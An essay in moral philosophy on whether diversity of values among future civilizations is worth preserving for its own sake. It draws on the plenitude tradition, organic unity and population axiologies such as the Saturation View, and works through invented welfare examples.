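# Is diversity of values among civilizations worth preserving for its own sake?

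## What it means to value diversity for its own sake

Human societies have always judged good and bad by different standards, and the civilizations of the distant future might keep many value systems or all come to share one. A civilization here is a large and lasting society able to run its own affairs, such as a settled star system or a group of them. Its value system is the set of ends, duties and priorities by which it judges what is good and decides what to do. Having many value systems could bring benefits. A disaster that ruins one society may spare another that is organized differently, and people can learn from neighbours who live differently. To value diversity for its own sake is to think that it makes the future better apart from such benefits. The harder questions are whether that view is right and how much of other good things it would be worth giving up to keep diversity.

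Three invented futures for 100 settled star systems illustrate the choice. The welfare figures are also invented, and they assume that welfare, meaning how well the lives in a system go, can be measured and added up. In Unified, a single way of life prevails everywhere under one authority, and each system has a welfare of 10. In Competing, ten ways of life persist under ten independent powers, and rivalry among them lowers welfare to 9 per system. In Federated, the same ten ways of life persist under one authority that keeps the peace, and welfare is 9.8 per system.

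| Future | Ways of life | Powers at the top | Welfare per system | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Competing | 10 | 10 | 9 | 900 |
| Federated | 10 | 1 | 9.8 | 980 |

Suppose too that the totals already include all of variety's effects on people, including the protection it gives against disaster, the lessons it offers and the friction it causes. Then a welfarist, who holds that how good a world is depends only on how well the lives in it go, ranks Unified first. Anyone who prefers Federated has to explain what makes up for the 20 missing units. The obvious answer is that ten ways of life are better than one, but they might instead value peoples governing themselves.

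### Ends and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs be met, perhaps because this brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why each answer is good, we eventually can only reply that something just is good. That thing has intrinsic value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it is a means to something else, as a varied set of tools is a means to finishing a complicated job.

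Suppose someone wants the world to contain ten different ways of life. If the reason is that some would survive a plague that killed the rest, diversity is valued as a means to survival, and its value is instrumental. If the reason is that a world with ten is simply a better world, diversity is valued for its own sake. Diversity can have both kinds of value, so proof that it is useful does not count for or against its being good in itself. A person who is fond of variety on both grounds may find it hard to tell which one explains the preference.

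Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this way of talking conflates two distinctions. A thing has final value when it is good as an end and not merely as a means. It has intrinsic value, in the strict sense, when its goodness depends on its own properties and not on its relations to other things. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) borrows the example of Napoleon's hat, which may be worth treasuring as an end, but only because Napoleon wore it. The same could be true of civilizations. Someone might treasure ten ways of life because human beings developed them over thousands of years, but care nothing for ten that a random process had produced. Many philosophers still use "intrinsic" for whatever is good for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this usage by appeal to tradition. The word has that wider sense below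 except where the difference matters.

### What belongs to the group

A single frog has a height and a weight, but diversity requires a collection, such as a frog and a human, or a frog and the microbes in its gut. Baum and Owe call such a collection a "group object" and hold that any intrinsic value diversity has belongs to the group object, not to its members. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, likewise treats diversity as a property of a whole system and complains that people in policy debates often attribute it to a single option they favour for other reasons.

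Valuing diversity for its own sake changes what counts as a loss. Suppose two of the ten civilizations are nearly identical and one of them dies out. The lives and whatever was admirable in that society are lost, but almost no diversity is, because its twin remains. If the one civilization unlike all the others dies out instead, the same number of deaths comes with a large loss of diversity. Since people could grieve for the lives and the society in either case, grief at the end of a civilization is poor evidence that they value diversity itself. The term "biodiversity" has a similar ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* explains that it may refer to a collection of species or to the amount of variation in that collection, and that much of the argument over its value depends on which one a writer means. To value diversity itself is to think that a whole can have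 more value than its members contribute individually, an idea philosophers call organic unity.

Stirling compared how ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields use the concept of diversity, and found that they all rely on some combination of three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how even their shares are, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. Increasing any one of them while holding the others fixed makes a group more diverse, but none is enough alone. A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, because the beetles are more alike. An energy supply that takes 90 per cent from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources, because its shares are less even.

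The 100 star systems are balanced when ten ways of life have ten systems each. If one way of life held 91 systems and the other nine held one each, variety would still be ten, but a traveller could cross most of settled space without noticing it. If the ten differed only in dress and cooking, disparity would be so slight that Federated would gain little diversity in exchange for its missing 20 units. Stirling remarks that diversifying on purpose usually involves a sacrifice, since it means taking up options that one would otherwise rate lower. The gap between 10 and 9.8 is a sacrifice of that kind.

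In practice, disparity also comes before the other two properties, because nobody can count types or compare their shares without first deciding what makes two things different in type. The ten ways of life might count as three hundred under fine distinctions, or as two under coarse ones. Biologists can at least appeal to genetic distance, but any measure of how far apart two value systems are must start with a choice about which differences matter.

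Most defenders of diversity are thinking of differences in type, not in amount. Ten systems whose welfare ranged from 1 to 10 would differ only in amount. Baum and Owe observe that the usual intuitions in favour of biological and social diversity concern types of life and types of people, while the familiar counterexamples, such as making a rich population more diverse by adding poor people, concern amounts of something good. The line between type and amount can blur, but it is clear enough here to show that someone can value many ways of life without wanting some of them to be miserable.

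### Four things that could be diverse

"Ten ways of life" still doesn't specify what varies. It could be value systems, ways of life, people's experiences, or centres of power. One of these can vary without the others, and an argument for diversity in one may not support diversity in the others.

Civilizations with different values can have nearly the same way of life. Two star systems might have the same farms, schools, marriages and courts, but people in one keep them out of obedience to a god, while people in the other keep them because they believe these arrangements make them happy. Their ways of life could diverge if someone invented a drug that gave the same happiness without the farms, because the second system would no longer need the farms to be happy. Civilizations that share their highest values can also live very differently. A monastery world and a world of trading ports might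 both put honesty and the relief of suffering above everything else and have almost nothing else in common.

Experiences can vary within a single way of life. One uniform civilization could offer its members mathematics, mountaineering, parenthood and music. Conversely, ten civilizations with very different customs could all use the same drug to keep their citizens in the same mild contentment. Separate centres of power can also share a way of life. Ten neighbouring states with one religion, one code of law and one cuisine might arm against each other over a moon they all want. The Federated case is the reverse, with ten ways of life and no rival powers.

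Diversity of values is harder to value for its own sake than other kinds of diversity. A moral view is partly a view about what has intrinsic value, so anyone who values moral diversity for its own sake thinks it is intrinsically good that people disagree about what is intrinsically good. Baum and Owe find this position "not implausible", since moral disagreement may be one more part of the variety of human society. But they also note that someone confident in her own morality must think that people who disagree with her hold inferior views and pursue ends that are immoral, or at least not the best. She can enjoy foreign music without making any such judgment. One could therefore consistently want many ways of life and many kinds of experience while hoping that everyone comes to share the same values.

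*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach. A singleton could also exist without a government. If every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, Bostrom would count those cultures, together with their common values, as one agency.

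In a multipolar future, several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest. Competing is multipolar. Unified is a singleton, and on Bostrom's account it would remain one even if its authority dissolved and only the shared values remained. Federated has ten ways of life, but it is also a singleton, provided that its peacekeepers can put down any challenge to themselves and settle disputes over territory and taxes. Bostrom says a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could hold a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of independent powers in a future is therefore a separate matter from the number of ways of life.

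Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. A singleton could cause it, and Bostrom thinks a future singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge before it started. But a stable order need not have fixed values. A world republic could last for a million years and still let its voters change its aims in every generation.

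### Moore's isolation test

To judge whether something is good in itself, one has to set aside its effects. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed doing this by imagining that the thing exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He thought this test counted against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it absurd that a world of pleasure alone should be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also with knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. In the book's last chapter, "The Ideal", he concluded that the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things. Diversity is not one of them, though his conclusion leaves room for lesser goods.

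Diversity cannot exist on its own, because something has to be diverse, so the test must compare two groups that differ only in their diversity. Baum and Owe imagine a capsule that survives the destruction of the universe and ask whether it would be better for it to hold three different objects or three of the same kind. They know of no earlier attempt to apply the test to diversity. For civilizations, we could compare two universes, each with 100 star systems and a welfare of 10 in every system, and ask whether the one with ten ways of life is better than the one with a single way of life. No system ever hears of another, so nobody learns from the variety or enjoys it, and no disaster threatens any of them.

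A person who says yes values diversity for its own sake. She may still choose Unified over Federated, because the isolation test shows only that she gives diversity some weight, and that weight may be less than 20 units. A person who is indifferent between the two universes values diversity only for its effects, if she values it at all.

The test relies on people's ability to imagine variety without its benefits. People who have spent their lives among those benefits may still be influenced by them after agreeing to set them aside. Korsgaard's distinction shows that the test can also miss value that depends on history. Napoleon's hat, considered alone in an empty universe, has no link to Napoleon to set it apart from any other hat. If the variety of human civilizations matters as an end because of the history behind it, a comparison that removes the history will miss that value.

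Some philosophers and other writers hold that variety is good in itself, so a universe with ten ways of life is better than one with fewer, even if no life in it goes better. Others value variety only for the safety, knowledge and good lives it helps to produce. A third group regards differences in values as errors. On their view, if some value system is correct, then each departure from it is a mistake, and a more varied future contains more kinds of mistake. A fourth group starts from self-determination, the claim of a people to govern itself and shape its own way of life, and holds that outsiders must respect that claim whether the result is more variety or less.

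## Older arguments that variety makes a world better

The oldest arguments that variety is good in itself come from Greek and Christian accounts of why God made the world. In the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the origin of the universe, the speaker says that the maker was good and so begrudged nothing its existence. He therefore copied every kind of living thing for which there was an eternal pattern. After producing the immortal beings, he told the lesser gods to make the mortal ones, because the universe would have been incomplete without them. Lovejoy (1936), in *The Great Chain of Being*, named this idea the principle of plenitude and traced it through two thousand years of philosophy. He used the name for several claims, including that every possible kind of being must exist and that a world is better the more things it contains. Only the last of these, a claim about value, is needed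 to ask whether future civilizations should differ.

Plotinus, who reworked Plato's philosophy in the third century, saw that if the best world contains every grade of being, as believers in plenitude hold, it contains the low grades too. He compared people who complain about them to a spectator who complains that a tragedy includes slaves and peasants as well as heroes. Animals kill and eat each other, but Plotinus thought it better for an animal to be eaten than never to have lived. He also accepted conflict, because he thought the greatest form of difference is opposition. Of the three invented futures, this reasoning seems to favour Competing. It has no more ways of life than Federated, but Plotinus could treat the hostility among its rulers as part of its fullness and not only as a drawback.

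Thomas Aquinas gave a more careful version in the thirteenth century. In *The Diversity among Things in General*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that God made things to share and represent his goodness. No single creature could represent that goodness adequately, so God made many different ones, each supplying something that others lack. A second creature of the same kind would lack whatever the first one lacked, so Aquinas ranked difference in kind above difference in number. He thought that perishable things have many members of each kind so that the kind will last. He also denied that two worlds of the same sort would be better than one, since by that reasoning three would be better than two, and so on without end.

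He makes a similar point about an angel and a stone. In the version Baum and Owe quote, an angel is better than a stone, but it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. The longer passage that Lovejoy gives makes a stronger claim: two natures are better than one, so a universe of angels and other things is better than a universe of angels alone. If an angel by itself is worth 100 units and a stone 1, two angels add up to 200 and an angel and a stone to 101. Their difference in kind must therefore be worth more than 99 units for the mixed pair to be better. Federated, by comparison, has to make up only 20 units in 1,000.

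In his *Theodicy* of 1710, a book on why a good God permits evil, Leibniz wrote that wisdom requires variety. Nobody, he thought, would call it reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, to eat only partridge, or to break all one's porcelain in order to drink from gold cups. He extended the point to morals, holding that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, and he was not sure that God would prefer one man to the entire species of lions.

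The library example is persuasive partly because a reader has no use for a second copy of the *Aeneid*. If a thousand copies went to a thousand towns that had no Virgil, none would be wasted. A good way of life repeated in a hundred star systems is more like the books in those towns, because the people of each system have only their own lives to live. The example therefore fits the point of view of a collector, or of a God looking over his creation, better than that of the inhabitants.

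Leibniz thought the best world would combine variety with order, so having many kinds of things would not be enough by itself. In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he wrote that God chose the world that is simplest in hypotheses and richest in phenomena, which means that a few laws produce a great wealth of effects. In *The Principles of Philosophy, or the Monadology* (1714), he identified perfection with as much variety as possible together with as much order as possible.

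### What survives without a creator

These writers all started from a perfect being, but they needed it for different purposes. Plato used God's generosity to explain why there are many kinds of thing. Generosity explains this only if existence is a good thing to give each kind, and Lovejoy points out that Plato assumed this without saying so. God's generosity therefore cannot show that variety is good. Rejecting God doesn't weaken Plato's assumption, though it had little support to begin with.

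Aquinas argued that variety makes the world better because many kinds of creatures together represent God better than one kind could. A secular version of this argument would have to replace God with something else that no single way of life can contain, such as the full range of what people can do and enjoy. A world of monasteries and a world of trading ports would then each include something the other leaves out. But for Aquinas, variety made up for the limits of creatures. He held that a perfect image of God would not need others alongside it, and that one means is enough when it is fully adequate to the end. By the same reasoning, if a single civilization could contain everything worth having, there would be no need for a second kind.

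Leibniz relied on God most heavily. He admitted that one can imagine worlds without sin or suffering and insisted that they would be inferior to ours, but said he could not show this in detail. His evidence was that God had chosen this world. Anyone who doubts that a perfect being chose it cannot conclude that a mixture of lions and lambs is worth having just because our world contains one. Voltaire's novel *Candide* (1759) seems to caricature this optimism in Dr Pangloss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* describes Pangloss as refusing to acknowledge the badness of things.

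William King, an Anglican archbishop whose defence of God's goodness Leibniz admired, argued from plenitude that a world without predators would be worse because it would contain less life. Another clergyman, whom King's editor quoted with admiration, added that predators make room for more species. Lovejoy points out the paradox that, in such arguments, how desirable it is for a thing to exist has nothing to do with how excellent it is. By this reasoning, a civilization built on slavery would be worth having as long as no other civilization resembled it, a conclusion few people would now accept.

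A more limited claim, that a wider range of good things is better than a narrower one, avoids this result. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) cites the tradition of plenitude in support of a claim of this kind about variety among excellent lives. The more limited claim does not depend on a creator. It rests on people's intuitions about the comparison once they understand it, rather than on a proof that variety is good, which older arguments tried to give.

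The older writers had little to say about differences among societies. They gave humanity a single place in the scale of being, between the animals and the angels. Many thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries praised the variety of nature while hoping that people everywhere would come to share one morality, one natural religion and one standard of taste. According to Lovejoy, this changed in the late eighteenth century, when Romantic writers, especially in Germany, began to treat diversity as part of what makes human life and art excellent. These writers had grown up with the teaching that God delights in making new kinds of things, and with the older teaching that people should imitate God. The idea that ten human civilizations might be better than one because they differ owes more to the Romantics than to Plato.

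### Organic unity

Moore made it possible to discuss the value of variety without theology. His principle of organic unities, in *Principia Ethica*, holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. An object nobody is aware of has very little value, and so does mere awareness, but enjoyment of the object's beauty is among the greatest goods. If the object and the awareness were worth 1 unit each and the enjoyment were worth 20, the other 18 units would belong to the whole rather than to either part.

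In Federated, the 980 units of welfare are the value of the parts. A defender can add that the ten ways of life have more than 20 further units of value as a whole. Moore's principle shows that this belief is coherent, but not that it is true, since a whole can also be worth less than its parts. Moore thought that pleasure taken in another person's pain makes matters worse, even though pleasure by itself is, if anything, slightly good. His principle does not establish whether combining ten ways of life adds value (as with the enjoyment of beauty), reduces it (as with the enjoyment of another's pain), or does neither.

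The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that, other things being equal, it is better to combine two dissimilar goods than two similar ones. Roderick Chisholm reports this principle in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986) under the name *bonum variationis*, the good of variety. On this principle, someone who has spent an hour with a fine painting does better to spend the next hour with an equally fine piece of music than with another copy of the painting, even if neither would bore her. The principle applies only to goods, so a cruel civilization gains no value from being unusual. The goods also have to be combined, which is easiest to picture when one person has both of them, and no one lives in every civilization.

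In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that things have intrinsic value according to their degree of organic unity, meaning the unification of diverse material. Other things being equal, a thing has more organic unity if its material is more diverse or more tightly unified. A theory that explains the tides, a falling apple and the orbits of the planets by one law has a high degree of organic unity, much as Leibniz's best world does. A junk heap is very diverse but hardly unified, and a block of pure iron is the reverse.

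A believer in plenitude thinks that adding another way of life always improves the world. On Nozick's view, it does so only if the gain in diversity outweighs the loss of unity. Suppose, for illustration, that we rate diversity and unity from 0 to 10 and multiply the two. Ten civilizations with a diversity of 6 and a unity of 5 score 30. If an eleventh, very different civilization raises diversity to 7 but lowers unity to 4, the score falls to 28, so someone who accepts Nozick's account can welcome the first ten and still have reason to reject the eleventh.

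### The value of one more of the same kind

Variety can also matter when the different things don't form a whole. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles under which adding people has more value when the population is small. He pointed out that we work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few are left. The first members of a kind may add more to the world than later ones, even if their lives are equally good.

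Hurka wrote about the number of people, but the idea also applies to civilizations. Suppose that the first star system with a given way of life adds 10 units of value, the second adds 9 and the third adds 8. Three systems with different ways of life are then worth 30 units, compared with 27 for three that share the same one. The gain comes entirely from avoiding repetition, so it exists even if none of the three knows about the others.

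The example of endangered species supports the principle less than it seems to, because the last few rhinoceroses are also the parents of any future ones, so saving them is a means to having the species. The principle is also hard to apply to people, because a child in the third system may have a life as good as any child's in the first, yet her life adds less to the world because of what exists elsewhere. Hurka can reply that he is ranking worlds, and that she has the same claim to help and respect as anyone else. In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, Hudson argued that the principle is no improvement on the two rules Hurka hoped to better, which rank populations by their total or average happiness.

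### Civilizations that never meet

Ten civilizations may be so far apart that none ever learns of another. People who believe in plenitude or think that repetition lowers value can still count the different kinds. People who value organic unity have to ask whether the ten form a unified whole. Baum and Owe would call them a group object, but a teaspoon and a distant star are also a group object, and nobody would call those unified.

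Aquinas and Leibniz could both appeal to God to explain how separate things form one whole. In *The Diversity among Things in General*, the world is one because its parts are ordered to each other and to God. In Leibniz's *Monadology*, the world consists of simple substances that never act on one another. Each reflects the universe from its own point of view, as a city looks different from each side, and their histories fit together because God arranged them in advance. Civilizations out of contact could be parts of a whole in that sense. Without a planner, whatever unites them must come from the civilizations themselves.

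The ten civilizations are most likely connected by common descent. If settlers from Earth founded all ten, each continues the same history, much as French and Romanian both continue Latin whether or not their speakers ever meet. On Nozick's account, this weak connection would give their variety some value, but less than if they also responded to one another's books and music. Contact would strengthen the connection, but it would also tend to make them more alike as they borrowed each other's tools and customs. Someone who values organic unity should therefore want enough contact to connect the ten, but not so much that they merge.

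This complicates the isolation test, which compares two universes whose civilizations never learn of one another. A person who sees no advantage in the varied universe may think either that variety has no value of its own or that it has value only as part of a whole, which the test removes by isolating the civilizations. To tell which she believes, we would have to put the civilizations in contact and somehow hold their welfare fixed.

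### Too much variety

McShane (2016), whose argument Baum and Owe discuss, imagines a natural world with so many kinds of things, so different from each other, that hardly any unity or cohesion is possible, and concludes that there can be too much biodiversity. The human equivalent might be a thousand civilizations with no common idea of a promise, a gift or an insult. Baum and Owe reply that the obvious problem with McShane's world is instrumental, because too many species disrupt how an ecosystem works. Anyone asking about intrinsic value has to set that disruption aside.

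The reply is enough to defend plenitude. If the thousand civilizations live as well as ten would have, a believer in plenitude can say that they make a better world, and that people doubt it only because they cannot help imagining wars and misunderstandings. The reply is weaker against someone who shares Nozick's view, because she thinks cohesion is part of what makes the whole good, so its loss counts even when nobody is worse off. She can hold that every new kind is a gain in diversity but that, beyond some number, the loss of unity is greater.

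### Taste and ethics

Sher (1999) rejects the idea that social diversity has intrinsic value. According to Baum and Owe, he argues that people who claim it does are expressing an aesthetic taste, which is a matter of personal opinion and not a basis for moral judgment. The clearest statement of the opposite view that Baum and Owe could find comes from Yee (2014), who calls diversity beautiful, glorious and special, and adds, "We just like it." This supports Sher's charge, but Baum and Owe answer that all claims about intrinsic value may rest on intuition. Someone who says that pain is bad in itself also soon runs out of reasons, and if that disqualifies a belief, it disqualifies a large part of moral philosophy.

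Their answer addresses a general complaint about intuition, but a more specific worry is that the intuitions in favour of variety are mostly those of a spectator. Plotinus compared the world to a play. Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century philosopher, compared it to a picture that is more beautiful for having some ugly colours in it. Unlike an ugly patch of paint, a person with a miserable place in the pattern suffers. The claim that variety is good only among good things avoids the worst of this problem. In Federated, every system has a welfare of 9.8, so nobody has to be miserable for the sake of variety. But each system still gives up 0.2 units for a whole that its people may never see.

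Moore faced a similar problem with beauty. He imagined a very beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and held that it was better for the beautiful world to exist. But by the last chapter of the same book, he judged the value of unseen beauty to be negligible compared with the value of someone enjoying it. If the value of variety is like the value of beauty, most of it depends on people who know several civilizations and can appreciate how they differ.

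## Theories that count variety when ranking populations

To test Hurka's idea that later members of a kind add less value, we need a population axiology, which is a rule for ranking populations by who exists and how well their lives go. Nearly all well-known axiologies ignore variety and imply that the best future would consist of copies of a single kind of life. *The Saturation View* contains a short proof of this. William MacAskill wrote the draft, based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, and the research organization Forethought published it.

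### Why standard theories favour copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only slightly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. His proof that Homogeneity is better relies on two principles. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if the same individuals exist in both and some are better off in it while nobody is worse off. Under the Anonymity principle, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare.

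Suppose Variety has just three people, with welfare of 8, 9 and 10. If the first two rise to 10 without becoming any more alike, the new world is better than Variety by Pareto. If copies of the person who started at 10 then replace all three, everyone's welfare is still 10, so by Anonymity the world is as good as before. This last world is Homogeneity, which is therefore better than Variety. The same steps lead from Federated to Unified. Every star system rises from 9.8 to 10, and then one way of life replaces the ten.

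Anonymity alone also implies that the two universes in the isolation test are equally good, whatever ways of life they contain, because welfare is the same in both. Anyone who prefers the varied universe has to reject anonymity.

The proof needs both principles, and a defender of variety can keep Pareto and give up only Anonymity when the two worlds contain different people, because Pareto then doesn't apply. But if the same settlers would all be slightly happier sharing one way of life, Pareto implies that the change would be an improvement, however much variety disappeared. To hold that variety can be worth some loss of welfare in such a case, one has to give up Pareto as well.

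MacAskill keeps a limited version of the Pareto principle, which applies only when every individual stays the same in kind. He compares this to how someone who values nature for its own sake must limit the principle. She could still think a change made the world worse if it ruined the natural environment, even though it made everyone slightly richer and so satisfied Pareto.

He expects the problem to become practical if people learn to make digital minds. People could then search for the design that gives the most welfare for the resources it uses, and copy it without limit. A theory based only on levels of welfare would imply that they should.

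### Heteric welfarism

In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) proposes a smaller change to welfarism. His "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different", ranks worlds by diversity of experience as well as by the amount of welfare and the fairness of its distribution. Other things being equal, a world is better when the experiences in it are more varied. He introduces the idea with a choice between settling distant stars with many copies of one founding population and settling fewer stars with different populations.

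Livermore's theory resembles egalitarianism. Egalitarians care about how welfare is distributed over people, which cannot be determined from any one person's life, and Livermore also cares about how it is distributed over kinds of experience. He attaches no value to anything outside experience, so he would be indifferent between Moore's two unseen worlds, one beautiful and one ugly. He also regards his theory as compatible with value monism, because welfare could still be the only good. But the theory is not welfarist in the strict sense used so far, because two worlds in which lives go equally well can differ in value.

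Livermore accepts that he must give up two principles, Indifference and Ordering. Indifference is the principle that two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both, which would mean diversity could never make a difference. Ordering is the Pareto principle in MacAskill's proof. If Livermore kept it, diversity could break ties but could never outweigh even a tiny gain in one person's welfare. He keeps versions of both principles that apply when two worlds are equally diverse.

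The theory also conflicts with treating people as equals. Suppose a limited supply of medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform culture. Diversity gives a reason to save the small group. Livermore thinks equal respect may override that reason. He is more willing to let diversity decide who gets a scarce fertility treatment, where the choice affects which people will exist. A civilization at risk of dying out raises both questions, because its living members have a claim to equal treatment, but its future generations depend on what others decide.

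### How the Saturation View works

Livermore does not specify how much diversity is worth compared with welfare. The Saturation View replaces the separate term for diversity with a single formula in which welfare counts for less when there is already a lot of welfare of the same kind.

The calculation begins with a list of things that can go well or badly. These could be whole lives, but MacAskill prefers experiences. He sorts them into types by qualities such as whether they involve joy or awe, how complex they are, and what they are about. An experience's type does not depend on how good it is, so making somebody worse off does not by itself create variety. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie closer together.

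Each good experience adds intensity at its own place in the landscape and, more weakly, at places nearby. The better the experience, the more intensity it adds. A saturation function then converts the intensity at each place into what MacAskill calls illumination. The function is concave, which means that each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and bounded, which means that illumination never goes above a ceiling. He compares this to lamps shining on a colour wheel: the first few in the red area make it much brighter, but the thousandth hardly changes it. Bad experiences produce a separate, negative illumination in the same way. The value of a world w is the total positive illumination minus the total negative illumination:

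V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here s is a place in the landscape, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at s, and φ is the saturation function. C(s) is the most value that s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each part of the landscape.

An earlier proposal, *Replication Ethics* (2017), discounts copies more heavily than the Saturation View does. It held that identical lives have no independent value and that many sufficiently similar lives are worth little more than the same number of identical ones. It called for a measure of the distance between lives to make this precise. It also pointed out that, in a large enough population, some lives must be similar enough for the rule to apply. On the Saturation View, a second copy of a wonderful experience can be worth almost as much as the first, and the loss becomes serious only when there are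 very many copies.

### A landscape of nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the formula with a toy version that has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold experiences that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the centre holds those that are barely either. An outer experience divides its intensity equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore reaches four cells and an edge type reaches six. A central experience reaches only its own cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x+1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

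The populations in this example are invented, and its results do not appear in MacAskill's draft. A world with 6 units of welfare in one edge type has an intensity of 1 in each of the six cells that type reaches, so it is worth 6 × 0.5, or 3. Another 6 units of the same type raise the total to 4, and 6 more raise it to 4.5. Sixty units in all give each cell an intensity of 10 and the world a value of 6 × 10/11, or about 5.45, and no amount of welfare of that type can bring the total to 6.

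If 60 units are divided equally among the eight outer types, each type gets 7.5. Each corner type adds 1.875 to each of its four cells, and each edge type adds 1.25 to each of its six. The resulting intensity is 4.375 in each corner cell, 7.5 in each edge cell and 12.5 in the centre. Applying φ to each cell's intensity and summing over the nine cells gives about 7.71.

| Population | Total welfare | Value |
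|---|---|---|
| One edge type | 60 | 5.45 |
| Eight outer types, equal shares | 60 | 7.71 |
| Eight outer types, equal shares | 30 | 6.77 |
| Two opposite edge types, equal shares | 60 | 7.73 |
| One edge type | Any amount | Below 6 |

With only 30 units, the eight types are worth more than any amount of welfare in a single type. If both worlds had the same number of people, the varied one could have far lower average welfare and still be better. The toy model therefore gives variety much more weight than someone who wanted only a slight preference for it would want.

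Having more types doesn't always raise the score, either. In the toy model, two opposite edge types score slightly more than all eight types together, because the two reach every cell and leave the corners a little brighter. This is possible because each type covers so much of the grid. In the full theory, each type reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, so covering it all would take a huge number of types. But a population could still gain little from adding many types if they were all close to ones it already had.

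### What the ceiling prevents

The Saturation View avoids two well-known problems with total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. The first is what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. In the toy model, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so a world of them is worth less than 1 however many there are, while a varied world of excellent experiences can be worth close to 9.

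The other problem is fanaticism, which means giving up a guaranteed excellent outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one. In the toy model, value cannot exceed 9, so a guaranteed world worth 7.71 is better than any gamble with less than an 85 per cent chance of a better world and nothing otherwise.

Livermore responds to the Repugnant Conclusion without using a ceiling. He suspects that people picture a huge number of similar lives and dislike the sameness as well as the low quality. When he imagines a large population whose lives are barely worth living but as varied as those of a small, flourishing one, he no longer finds it obvious that preferring the large one is repugnant.

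### A better world for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds Homogeneity obviously better than Variety. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off without benefiting anyone, and asked what could be said to those people. *The Reified Referent* quotes MacAskill's reply that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about anyone being better off.

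*The Reified Referent*, an essay on this exchange, describes what amounts to an isolation test, with two people in sealed rooms. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second world, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world. According to the essay, the varied world can seem better only to an imaginary onlooker who sees into both rooms, and this onlooker's preferences should not count.

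The essay acknowledges that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either, but answers that a sum counts only what people feel, whereas a discount for similarity adds something nobody feels. One commenter replied that addition is also a method somebody chose. The essay then compares two people with welfare of 2 and 10 to two with 6 each, and points out that changing from one case to the other at least makes a difference to each person. That is true, but the total is 12 in both cases, so anyone who prefers 6 and 6 because it is more equal relies on a relation that neither person feels. The objection to variety therefore also counts against valuing equality for its own sake, and people who value equality that way have to explain why diversity is different.

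*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* makes a related complaint about a theory that adds up the average welfare of successive periods. That theory can rank an outcome as better even though the same people exist and all of them are worse off, which the paper calls a decisive drawback. Heteric welfarism and the Saturation View can also rank such an outcome as better if everyone becomes slightly less happy and much more varied.

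### Distant duplicates

A theory of value is separable if people who exist in the same condition whichever option we choose never affect which option is better. Most of us would expect this to hold, so that we could decide which of two colonies to found without knowing how happy the ancient Egyptians were. MacAskill accepts that his theory is not separable and thinks no theory that values variety could be, because a group's variety depends on how its members differ from one another.

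The toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose we could create either 12 units of welfare in the top edge type or 6 in the bottom edge type. If nothing else exists, the first option is worth 4 and the second 3. Now suppose that a distant civilization already has 60 units in the top type. The first option then adds about 0.08 and the second about 1.52, so the second becomes the better choice, even though neither option will ever affect that civilization.

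MacAskill replies that such cases are rare. If each experience lights only a tiny part of the landscape, aliens and Egyptians are irrelevant unless their experiences closely resembled ours. If they did, he thinks their number should matter, because after trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society it would be better to create something new. He also prefers a saturation function that is nearly a straight line until there are enormous numbers of similar experiences. The theory would then closely match total utilitarianism under ordinary conditions.

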